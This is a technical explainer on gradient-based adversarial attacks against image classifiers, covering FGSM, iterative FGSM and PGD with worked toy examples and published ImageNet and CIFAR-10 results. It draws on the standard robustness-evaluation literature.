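# Iterative gradient-sign attacks (iFGSM and PGD) and the black-box SimBA attack: how they work and how they compare

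## Background: adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and the one-step gradient attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In the usual case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the network then labels it as a different object. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a network that correctly labels an image as a tiger cat but, after such a change, labels it as a bus.

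The iterative fast gradient sign method (iFGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA) are three procedures for finding such changes. iFGSM and PGD use the network's derivatives to work out which way to move each pixel. SimBA uses only the probabilities that the network returns, and proceeds by trial and error. All three are often used to test models. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that a successful attack puts an upper bound on a model's robustness, but when a weak attack fails, the bound it gives is often too loose to be useful.

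NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces evasion of this kind to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy's and Biggio's groups independently used gradients to build adversarial examples. Szegedy's group ran a slow optimisation for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio repeated that step to produce iFGSM in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD their standard attack and trained networks to withstand it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Guo, Gardner and colleagues introduced SimBA, which does not use the gradient, in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

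### What the classifier returns and what the attacker maximises

To a classifier an image is a list of n numbers, x. For each of K classes the network computes a raw score, or logit, z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the predicted label is the first class.

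Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is, and the common choice is the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log p_y, where y is the true class. In the example it is about 0.41 if the first class is correct. It grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero. Training lowers this loss by changing the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image:

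maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where x + δ must still be a valid image

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Mądry and colleagues call this maximisation problem the inner maximisation because they nest it inside a second problem, which is to choose weights that keep the maximum low. Guo and colleagues write the attack as minimising p_y, which is the same goal because −log p_y rises exactly when p_y falls. Minimum-norm attacks instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) separates them from fixed-budget attacks.

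The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t and minimises L(x + δ, t) instead. The distinction matters most on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard benchmark has 1,000 classes. Kurakin and colleagues note that an untargeted attack there may only confuse one breed of sled dog with another.

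An attack can raise the loss considerably without changing the predicted label, because high loss is only a proxy for misclassification. While the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the true class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is correct. Once the loss exceeds log K, where K is the number of classes, the true class has a probability below 1/K. Some other class must then have a higher probability, so the prediction is wrong. This threshold is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. Between log 2 and log K, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

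### Two norms and two pixel scales

The size of δ is usually measured in one of two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or straight-line distance. An L∞ budget lets each value change by up to ε independently of the others, so the allowed region is a cube centred on the image. With an L2 budget the region is a ball, and a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

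The same numerical budget allows very different perturbations under the L∞ and L2 norms. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values per image. If every value changes by 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation has an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of 1.74. An L2 budget of 1.74 would also allow a few values to change from 0 to 1. This difference matters when comparing the gradient attacks, which usually work under an L∞ budget, with SimBA, whose perturbations Guo and colleagues measure in L2.

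Differences in pixel scale also cause confusion. Some papers, such as Kurakin and colleagues', store pixel values as integers from 0 to 255. Others, such as Carlini and Wagner's, divide by 255 and use 0 to 1, so ε = 8 on the larger scale is ε ≈ 0.031 on the smaller. A few reported values of ε fit neither scale. The well-known ImageNet demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues uses ε = 0.007 in the internal units of their network, GoogLeNet, which corresponds to 1 on the 0–255 scale, the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

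Goodfellow and colleagues justified small budgets by the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that precision. They often used far larger budgets in their own experiments. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, arguing that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read them. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm measures human perception perfectly. A budget is a convention, but it makes results comparable when everyone states it.

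### What the attacker can see, and what it costs

Brendel and colleagues sort attacks by the information they need. A gradient-based, or white-box, attack needs the network's architecture and weights to compute derivatives. A score-based attack needs only the output probabilities or logits for inputs the attacker chooses. A decision-based attack needs only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on their own model, called a surrogate, and hopes that they also fool the target. NIST classifies score-based and decision-based attacks as black-box evasion, and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) still uses the same two categories.

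iFGSM and PGD are white-box attacks unless someone runs them on a surrogate. SimBA is score-based. How realistic that makes it is open to dispute. Brendel and colleagues say that deployed systems rarely expose scores, whereas Guo and colleagues point to Google Cloud Vision and Clarifai, commercial image-recognition services that returned them. Presumably both are right about different systems, and SimBA's reach depends on what a given service chooses to return.

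The work an attack requires is also measured in different units for each kind of access. A forward pass runs an image through the network and produces the output. A backward pass, or backpropagation, works back from the loss and computes its derivative with respect to every pixel value at once. One gradient therefore takes one forward and one backward pass, whatever the size of the image. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by nudging each value up and down and comparing the outputs. Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019) note in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* that this takes two evaluations per value. For one CIFAR-10 image, that comes to 6,144 evaluations.

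Each of those evaluations is a query, meaning one input sent to the target model and one output read back. Queries take time and often cost money. Guo and colleagues quote Google's price as $1.50 per thousand images, and estimate that some earlier black-box attacks might cost up to $150 for a single image. Cinà and colleagues use the word "query" differently. They compare gradient attacks under a fixed limit on computation and count each forward pass and each backward pass as a query, so a single gradient step counts as two queries.

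### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM follows from one approximation. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the clean image, so that g_i is the rate at which the loss changes with pixel value i. For a small enough perturbation the loss is nearly linear:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n

The attacker cannot change L(x, y), so only the sum matters. Under an L∞ budget each δ_i may lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the rest, which means that the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The largest value of g_iδ_i is ε|g_i|, reached by setting δ_i to +ε where g_i is positive and to −ε where it is negative. Putting the terms back together gives

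x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

with the gradient ∇ taken with respect to the image. The cost is one forward and one backward pass. For a targeted attack the sign flips and the target replaces the true label: x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)).

The formula discards the size of each derivative. A pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly, because the L∞ budget limits each value separately and moving one less doesn't let another move more. Under an L2 budget, the step that most increases the linear approximation of the loss would be ε · g/‖g‖₂, which changes each value in proportion to its derivative.

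Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of all the |g_i|, or εmn if their average is m. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this product. The budget per pixel stays fixed while n runs into the thousands, so many tiny changes that each raise the loss add up to a large increase. Random noise of the same size raises the loss at some pixels and lowers it at others, so on average the effects cancel.

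For logistic regression, which computes a single linear score, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation in the cube. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 (0–1 scale). At the same budget on all ten digits, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of FGSM examples, and a maxout network, a deeper model with piecewise-linear units, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.1, where ε is measured on preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

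On ImageNet, increasing the budget barely helps FGSM. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that an ordinary Inception v3 network misclassifies about 22% of clean images and about 63–69% of FGSM images for every ε from 2 to 32 (0–255 scale). A larger budget can even make a one-step attack less effective. When the attack targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, accuracy falls from 78.4% on clean images to 30.8% at ε = 2 and 27.2% at ε = 4 and 8, then rises to 29.5% at ε = 16. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16, so an attack that always found the best perturbation would never do worse with the larger budget. The one-step attack must therefore be missing more effective perturbations at ε = 16.

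### A two-variable loss on which one long step fails

A loss with only two inputs is enough to show how that happens. Let a and b each range from −1 to 1, start at (0, 0), and take

L(a, b) = a + 0.5b − 3ab

The derivative with respect to a is 1 − 3b, and with respect to b it is 0.5 − 3a. At the start they are 1 and 0.5, both positive, so FGSM increases both inputs and, with ε = 1, moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation gives a loss of 1.5 there, but the actual loss is 1 + 0.5 − 3 = −1.5, which is lower than the starting loss of 0. The highest loss on the square is 3.5, at (1, −1).

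The gradient was correct at the starting point but changed along the step. Once a passes 1/6, the derivative with respect to b turns negative, so decreasing b would then raise the loss. Along the diagonal that FGSM follows, the loss rises to about 0.19 at (0.25, 0.25), returns to zero at (0.5, 0.5) and keeps falling after that. With any budget below 1/6, the same single step would have reached the highest loss within the budget. An attacker with a larger budget can take a small step and recompute the gradient, which is the idea behind iFGSM.

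Real networks are non-linear in a comparable way, though how much depends on their training. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the regions within which a network is exactly linear. It found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the network is more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions. The paper treats this as refuting the linear explanation of adversarial examples. This is certainly a problem for the strict version of that explanation, but the attack only requires that the non-linearity not cancel the increase in loss, and on many images it evidently does not.

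Reports differ on how adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples made against it, affects the curvature of the loss. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that it flattens the loss so much that simple attacks do about as well as elaborate ones. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found sharp, spurious curvature around the data points of an adversarially trained Inception network, enough to make one-step perturbations harmless. The results probably differ because Kurakin and colleagues had trained that network on one-step examples, and a network that meets only single long steps in training can learn to make its loss curve sharply where those steps land. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same breakdown in single-step training, where the full ε is no longer the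 strongest step even along the attack's own direction. Likewise, on the toy loss the strongest step along the diagonal is 0.25, a quarter of the budget.

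## Repeating the gradient-sign step: iFGSM

Kurakin and colleagues replaced FGSM's single step of size ε with repeated steps of a smaller size, α, and a new gradient before each one. Starting from the clean image, x_0 = x, the attacker repeats

x_{N+1} = Clip_{x,ε}( x_N + α · sign(∇L(x_N, y)) )

where N counts the steps. With α = ε and a single step this is FGSM again. Kurakin and colleagues called it the basic iterative method (BIM), and Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, kept that name in CleverHans, their library of reference attack code. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, call it I-FGSM.

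Without the clipping, repeated steps in one direction would carry a pixel value past the budget. For a single pixel value on the 0–255 scale, with clean value x and new value x′, Kurakin and colleagues define it as

Clip_{x,ε}(x′) = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

The inner maximum lifts a value that has fallen below zero or more than ε below the clean value. The outer minimum does the same job at the top. One full iteration then goes as follows:

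1. Run the current image x_N through the network and compute the loss for the true class.
2. Run a backward pass to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value, at x_N and not at the clean image.
3. Keep only the sign of each derivative: +1, −1, or 0 where the derivative is exactly zero.
4. Add α times the sign to each pixel value.
5. Move any value that is now more than ε from its clean value back to the edge of the budget.
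6. Move any value below 0 or above 255 back to the nearest valid value.

The formula does both kinds of clipping at once. The order of the two makes no difference, because the clean value lies inside both ranges. For example, if a pixel's clean value is 250 and ε = 8, the budget alone would allow 242 to 258, but the image format allows at most 255. With α = 1, the value reaches 255 after five upward steps, and clipping cancels every further upward step. If the derivative later turns negative, the value can come down again.

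Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 on the 0–255 scale and ran 20 steps at ε = 16. This takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes, compared with one of each for FGSM. Dong and colleagues mention setting α = ε/T for T steps. The steps then add up to at most ε, so no clipping is needed to stay within the budget, but a pixel value that reverses direction even once can no longer reach the edge of the budget.

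Anyone implementing the attack from a secondary description should check what gets clipped. Carlini and Wagner explain it correctly in words, but their printed formula clips each step instead of the result. Clipping a step of size α to ±ε has no effect when α is smaller than ε, so code that followed the formula literally would not keep the total perturbation within ±ε.

### Aiming at the least likely class

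Because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only confuse similar classes, Kurakin and colleagues also wrote a targeted version. The attacker looks up which class the network considers least probable for the clean image, calls it y_LL, and keeps it as the target throughout:

x_{N+1} = Clip_{x,ε}( x_N − α · sign(∇L(x_N, y_LL)) )

The plus becomes a minus, as in targeted FGSM, because lowering the loss for the target class raises its probability. The untargeted attack instead raises the loss for the true class. Everything else stays the same, including α and the number of steps. The attacker doesn't need to know the true label. For a well-trained classifier, the least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack can make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane.

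### The toy loss in small steps

On the two-variable loss from the previous section, L(a, b) = a + 0.5b − 3ab, a single step of ε = 1 ended at (1, 1) with a loss of −1.5. Here is the same problem with the same budget and α = 0.25:

| Step | Derivatives before the step (a, b) | New point (a, b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.25, −0.25 | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
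| 3 | 1, −1 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.75, −1.75 | (1, −0.5) | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2.5, −2.5 | (1, −0.75) | 2.88 |
| 6 | 3.25, −2.5 | (1, −1) | 3.50 |

The first step moves in the same direction as FGSM. At (0.25, 0.25) the derivative with respect to b is negative, so b starts to decrease while a keeps increasing. From the fifth step on, clipping keeps a at 1 while b continues to decrease until it reaches −1. The final loss of 3.5 is the maximum on the square. With the shortcut α = ε/T and T = 4, the run would have ended after four steps at (1, −0.5). It would not have reached b = −1 because the first step moved b in the wrong direction.

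Small steps do not guarantee this result. With α = 0.5, the first step goes to (0.5, 0.5), where both derivatives are negative, and the second step returns to (0, 0). The attack alternates between these two points forever. The loss is 0 at both, and a larger budget would change nothing because neither point is near the edge.

### Inception v3 in 2016

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues used full access to the weights to attack four ImageNet networks. Two were copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights, one was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and one was the larger Inception v4. For each network, they perturbed 1,000 random test images at ε = 16 (0–255 scale). The networks misclassified 62–70% of the FGSM images, 73–79% of the iFGSM images, and 99–100% of the images from the iterative least-likely-class attack.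 These rates include images that the networks had misclassified before perturbation.

The order of the three attacks is odd, though these are old results on networks of their time. The least-likely-class attack has the harder task, since it must produce one particular class out of a thousand, yet its images fooled the networks far more often than those of the attack that accepts any mistake. The Inception figures fit Carlini and Wagner's description of an untargeted attack as a substitute for running a targeted attack on every class and keeping the closest result, one that takes less computation but is often less accurate.

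A second experiment, on all 50,000 validation images, shows how the attacks' effect changes with the budget and when the defender has trained the network on one-step adversarial examples. The table gives the percentage of images that Inception v3 still classifies correctly.

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards least likely class | ordinary | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
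| One step towards least likely class | adversarial | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| iFGSM | ordinary | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| iFGSM | adversarial | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| Iterative least likely class | ordinary | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative least likely class | adversarial | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

### Training against one step does not protect against many

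At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network keeps 73.9% accuracy against the one-step attack (second row), less than four points below its clean accuracy, but only 1.5% against the iterative version, iFGSM, with the same target class and budget. Against iFGSM, it does slightly worse than the ordinary network at every budget.

Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of each training batch of 32 images with adversarial versions, newly generated against the current network. They drew ε at random for each image, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value. This training did not help against attacks that took more than one step.

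Part of the reason is probably that the network had learned to recognise the attack. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with plain FGSM, which uses the true label, accuracy was higher on the attacked images (86% to 89%) than on clean ones (76.6%). They call this label leaking, because a single sign step changes the image so regularly that the network can infer the correct label from the change. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is less predictable. The table uses examples aimed at the least likely class because training on them avoids the leak, but those examples also come from a single step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found sharp local curvature in a network trained this way. That curvature would hide the useful directions from a one-step attacker, but an attacker who recomputes the gradient can get round it.

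Kurakin and colleagues tried to remedy this by training on iterative examples, but the training took a lot of computation, significantly lowered accuracy on clean images, and did not make the network robust. They suspected that robustness might require much larger models. The approach worked on MNIST, a far easier problem. In the 2018 edition of the CleverHans report, Papernot and colleagues describe iFGSM from random starting points as the most effective source of training examples for MNIST, and credit it to Mądry's group.

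### Why did the untargeted attack stall?

Under iFGSM, the ordinary network's accuracy falls only from 28.1% to 25.9% when ε quadruples from 4 to 16. In the earlier of the two papers, Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets up to 128 and likewise found that the attack stopped improving at large ε. The images that survive at ε = 16 are about a third of those the network originally classified correctly. The least-likely-class attack leaves only 0.7% correct within the same budget, so adversarial examples exist for almost all of these images, but iFGSM fails to find them.

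Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the true class is among the five most probable. On clean images it is 94.1%, almost 16 points above top-1 accuracy. Under iFGSM at ε = 16 it is 28.8%, only 3 points above top-1, so the true class ranks second to fifth on only about 3% of images. On the rest, the attack either drives the true class out of the top five or leaves it on top, which may mean that it never started to make progress on some images.

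A vanishing gradient would have that effect. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and because the probabilities sum to one, their formula rearranges to

∇L(x, y) = sum over all wrong classes i of p_i · (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Each term in the gradient is weighted by the probability of a wrong class, so when the network is nearly certain of the true class, all the weights are close to zero. In exact arithmetic this would not affect iFGSM, which uses only the sign of the gradient. But computers round, and a derivative that rounds to zero has no sign. If all the derivatives round to zero, the image does not change, and every later iteration gives the same result.

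How certain the network must be for this to happen depends on the number format. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) study the problem in training, not in attacks. They measure certainty as the true class's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of the other logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient for the true class's logit rounds to zero once this margin passes about 16.6, where the wrong classes have a combined probability of about 0.00000006. The gradients for the other logits stay nonzero up to a margin of about 88. Between these two margins, the attacker still pushes the wrong classes up but no longer pushes the true class down, so some of the signs may be wrong.

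Rounding error also makes the gradient unreliable before anything reaches zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) bound the relative error by the largest possible rounding error divided by the size of the gradient, which shrinks along with the probability of the wrong classes. Taking the sign makes this worse, because a derivative made up entirely of rounding error still moves its pixel by a full α.

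Targeting another class avoids this problem. In one of Barron and colleagues' examples, the logits are 9, −9 and −9, and the first class is correct. The exact loss for the true class is about 0.00000003, which standard software returns as zero. The loss for the second class is 18, and its gradient is 1 for the true class's logit and −1 for the target's, the largest possible magnitudes. The least-likely-class attack therefore has its strongest gradient on images where the untargeted attack has none. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found near-zero loss on many images that had survived FGSM and proposed targeting the second most likely class instead.

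Saturation of this kind defeats attacks on some networks. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 defence on which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective at ε = 0.031 (0–1 scale). They divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which doesn't change any predictions, and the attack recovered much of its strength. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) similarly reports that stabilising the gradient computation made FGSM succeed on deliberately saturated networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) recorded zero gradients at the softmax layer during 20-step PGD runs and traced them to 32-bit arithmetic.

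The evidence is mostly against this having happened in Inception v3. In the earlier paper by Kurakin and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM falls almost to zero as ε approaches 128. If the first gradient had been exactly zero on a quarter of the images, FGSM would have left those images unchanged at any ε, and the network would have kept classifying them correctly. This result doesn't rule out a gradient made up entirely of rounding error, since almost any noise that large ruins a picture.

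Inception v3's training also makes that unlikely. Kurakin and colleagues note that it includes label smoothing by default, which lowers the true class's target probability from 1 and divides the rest among the other classes. At a smoothing factor of 0.1 with 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001, and a network that matched it exactly would have a margin of 2.2. Individual images will exceed that, but a third of the correctly classified ones seem unlikely to reach 16.6. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found logits between about −5 and 15 without smoothing, and between −0.55 and 4.5 at a factor of 0.1 (*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*).

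Label smoothing can also stall an iterative attack. Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with a smoothing factor of 0.9, kept 74.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8 (0–255 scale). The small steps had evidently got stuck, much as the toy run with α = 0.5 never leaves its loop. Ten larger steps lowered accuracy more than twenty small ones, and an attack that restarted from varied points lowered it to 0.15%. Saturation was not the cause, since an attack using a loss computed directly from the logits did hardly any better. This result is only an analogy for Inception v3, because smoothing gave noticeable protection only at factors above 0.3.

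The update rule and the architecture do not make a stall inevitable, since Dong and colleagues report that I-FGSM fooled an Inception v3 network on 100% of images, compared with 72.3% for FGSM. Their experiment may have differed from the 2016 one in step size, weights, choice of images or code, and the published accuracies do not show which difference mattered. Papernot and colleagues argued for shared reference code because of this sort of discrepancy, since high accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack was implemented weakly. A trap near the starting point seems a likelier cause of the 2016 stall than a saturated softmax, but the question is open. Measuring the loss and counting the zero derivatives on the images where the attack failed would do much to settle it.

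## Projected gradient descent: projection, random starts and restarts

iFGSM has no randomness in it, so a run that gets trapped near the clean image will get trapped again every time the attacker repeats it. PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, begins each run at a random point inside the budget, so a second run can end somewhere else. Under an L∞ budget, the steps that follow are the same as in iFGSM. The separate name comes from constrained optimisation, which Mądry and colleagues used to work out how to train a network that withstands attack.

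### Attack and defence as one problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean images small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that keep the loss small at the worst point near each image:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and S for the set of allowed perturbations, such as the L∞ cube. The maximum in brackets is the inner maximisation, which is the problem the attacker tries to solve.

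If the inner maximum of the loss is below log 2 for some image, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. But the maximum is hard to find because the loss is not a concave function of δ. It can have many separate peaks, and a gradient search may stop at a low one. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* therefore treats such a search as giving only a lower bound. If a run reaches a loss of 0.3, the maximum is at least 0.3 but could be 3.

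### Projection onto a cube is clipping

PGD under an L∞ budget repeats

x_{N+1} = Π( x_N + α · sign(∇L(x_N, y)) )

where Π is the projection: it replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it, measured in straight-line distance, and leaves other points alone. The name mentions descent although the attacker climbs, because descending on −L is the same as ascending on L. Mądry and colleagues' printed formula has the gradient at x instead of x_N. Code that followed it literally would repeat the FGSM direction at every step.

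For a cube, the projection is easy to work out. Let w be the point after the gradient step and v the allowed point that should replace it. The squared distance between them is

(v_1 − w_1)² + (v_2 − w_2)² + … + (v_n − w_n)²

and each v_i may lie anywhere between x_i − ε and x_i + ε regardless of the others. The attacker can therefore minimise each term separately. If w_i is inside its range, the best v_i is w_i itself. Otherwise it is the nearer end of the range. That is clipping, and lecture slides from the University of Waterloo derive the same result for any box.

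Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, define the allowed set as the part of the cube around the clean image that lies within the valid pixel range. On the 0–255 scale, each value may run from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(255, x_i + ε). This set is still a box, and projecting onto it is exactly the Clip operation in iFGSM. PGD and iFGSM therefore produce identical images if they use the same α and number of steps and both start at the clean image.

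Mądry and colleagues describe repeated FGSM as essentially PGD on the negative loss. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) treats PGD without random starts and the iterative fast gradient method as the same attack in its experiments. In the CleverHans library, Papernot and colleagues gave PGD the same parameters as the basic iterative method, plus a switch for the random start.

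Some papers nevertheless present projection as the difference between iFGSM and PGD. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, write that PGD projects the image onto the ε-ball "instead of clipping". The same wording appears in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021), and *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) makes projection the main difference. The formula that Tuna and colleagues print for iFGSM also adds each clipped step to the clean image instead of the current one so, taken literally, it never moves a pixel value more than α from its starting value. When a results table lists BIM and L∞ PGD separately, any gap between them must come from the random start, the settings or the code.

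### PGD under an L2 budget

With an L2 budget the allowed region is a ball, and both halves of the update change. Writing δ for the current perturbation and g for the gradient at the current image, one iteration computes

δ′ = δ + α · g/‖g‖₂

and then, if δ′ is longer than ε, shrinks it to length ε:

δ_new = δ′ · min(1, ε/‖δ′‖₂)

Under an L2 budget, projection and clipping give different results. Suppose that ε = 0.5 and δ′ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Projection rescales δ′ to (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and points the same way. Clipping each value to 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), which points in another direction and, at a length of about 0.71, exceeds the budget.

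Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step α long. Steps proportional to the gradient would leave some images practically unchanged and move others far outside the ball. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Wang and Zhang measured squared gradient lengths from about 3 × 10⁻³² to 45,000 over the test images, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1.

The meaning of α varies between implementations. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) uses the normalised step and describes α as an approximate L2 step length. The algorithm in *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) keeps the sign step and changes only the projection. A sign step changes each of the n input values by α, so its L2 length is α√n, or about 55α for a CIFAR-10 image.

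The result must also be a valid image. Clipping to the pixel range after rescaling cannot lengthen the perturbation, because it only moves values back towards the clean image. However, it doesn't always give the nearest point that satisfies both the perturbation limit and the pixel range.

### Random starts and restarts

Under an L∞ budget, the usual random start adds independent noise, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, to each pixel value. Under an L2 budget, the start can lie on the surface of the ball of radius ε. For example, the attack on radio receivers in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) draws Gaussian noise and rescales it to length ε.

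The starting point can determine which maximum the attack reaches, as the toy loss from the earlier sections shows. On L(a, b) = a + 0.5b − 3ab, with a and b between −1 and 1 and α = 0.25, the run from the centre reached the highest loss, 3.5 at (1, −1). A run from (−0.5, 0.5) ends elsewhere. The derivatives there are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for a and 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for b, so a decreases and b increases. The next point is (−0.75, 0.75), with a loss of 1.31, and the one after it is (−1, 1), with a loss of 2.5. At that corner the derivatives are −2 and 3.5, which both point outwards, so the projection cancels every further step. The attack stays at this local maximum and cannot detect the higher one in the opposite corner.

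If the label changed only above a loss of 3, this run would make the input look robust when it is not. Restarting from other random points reduces this risk. For very small steps, the starts that lead to (−1, 1) are those with b > a + 1/6, which make up 42% of the square. A single random start therefore misses the higher peak 42% of the time, and five independent starts all miss it about 1.3% of the time.

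A single random start can be worse than none. On this loss, the run from the centre reaches the higher peak, while a random start may miss it. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8 (0–255 scale) show that randomness can help or hurt the attack on real networks. Adding a small random move before the FGSM step strengthened the attack on an ordinary network, lowering accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%, but weakened it on a network trained against PGD, where accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.3%. The second network's loss is probably closer to linear within the budget, in which case the random move mostly uses up budget that the gradient step could have used better.

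Random starts can also help an attack avoid a loop like the one that trapped the toy run from the centre at α = 0.5. Starting from (0.1, −0.2) with the same step size, the attack moves to (0.6, 0.3), then (1, −0.2), and reaches (1, −1) two steps later. The step size must allow for longer distances, because a value that starts at −ε may need to move 2ε. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model* doubled the step from ε/40 to 2ε/40 for this reason when it added random starts to a 40-step attack.

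With restarts, an input counts as robust only if the attack fails in every run. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, Durgule (2026) ran 20 steps from each of three random starts on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and kept the worst result for each image. R runs of T steps take R × T gradient computations.

### A hundred thousand starts per image

The number of restarts an attacker needs depends on how much the peaks differ in height. To measure this difference, Mądry and colleagues took examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD on each from 100,000 uniformly random points in the L∞ cube until the loss levelled off. They tested both ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD.

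The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The peaks were about as far apart in L2 distance as two random points in the cube (about 1.4 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 on a 0–1 scale), and the angles between them were near 90 degrees. On the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The toy loss also dips between its two corners, but its peaks differ in height by a full unit. The networks had many separate peaks of nearly the same height, so the final loss from one run was usually a good estimate of the final loss from another.

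From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a first-order attacker, one who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary and compared limiting the attacker to gradients with the assumption in cryptography that an attacker has limited computing time. If the conjecture holds, a network trained to withstand PGD should also withstand other gradient attacks with the same budget.

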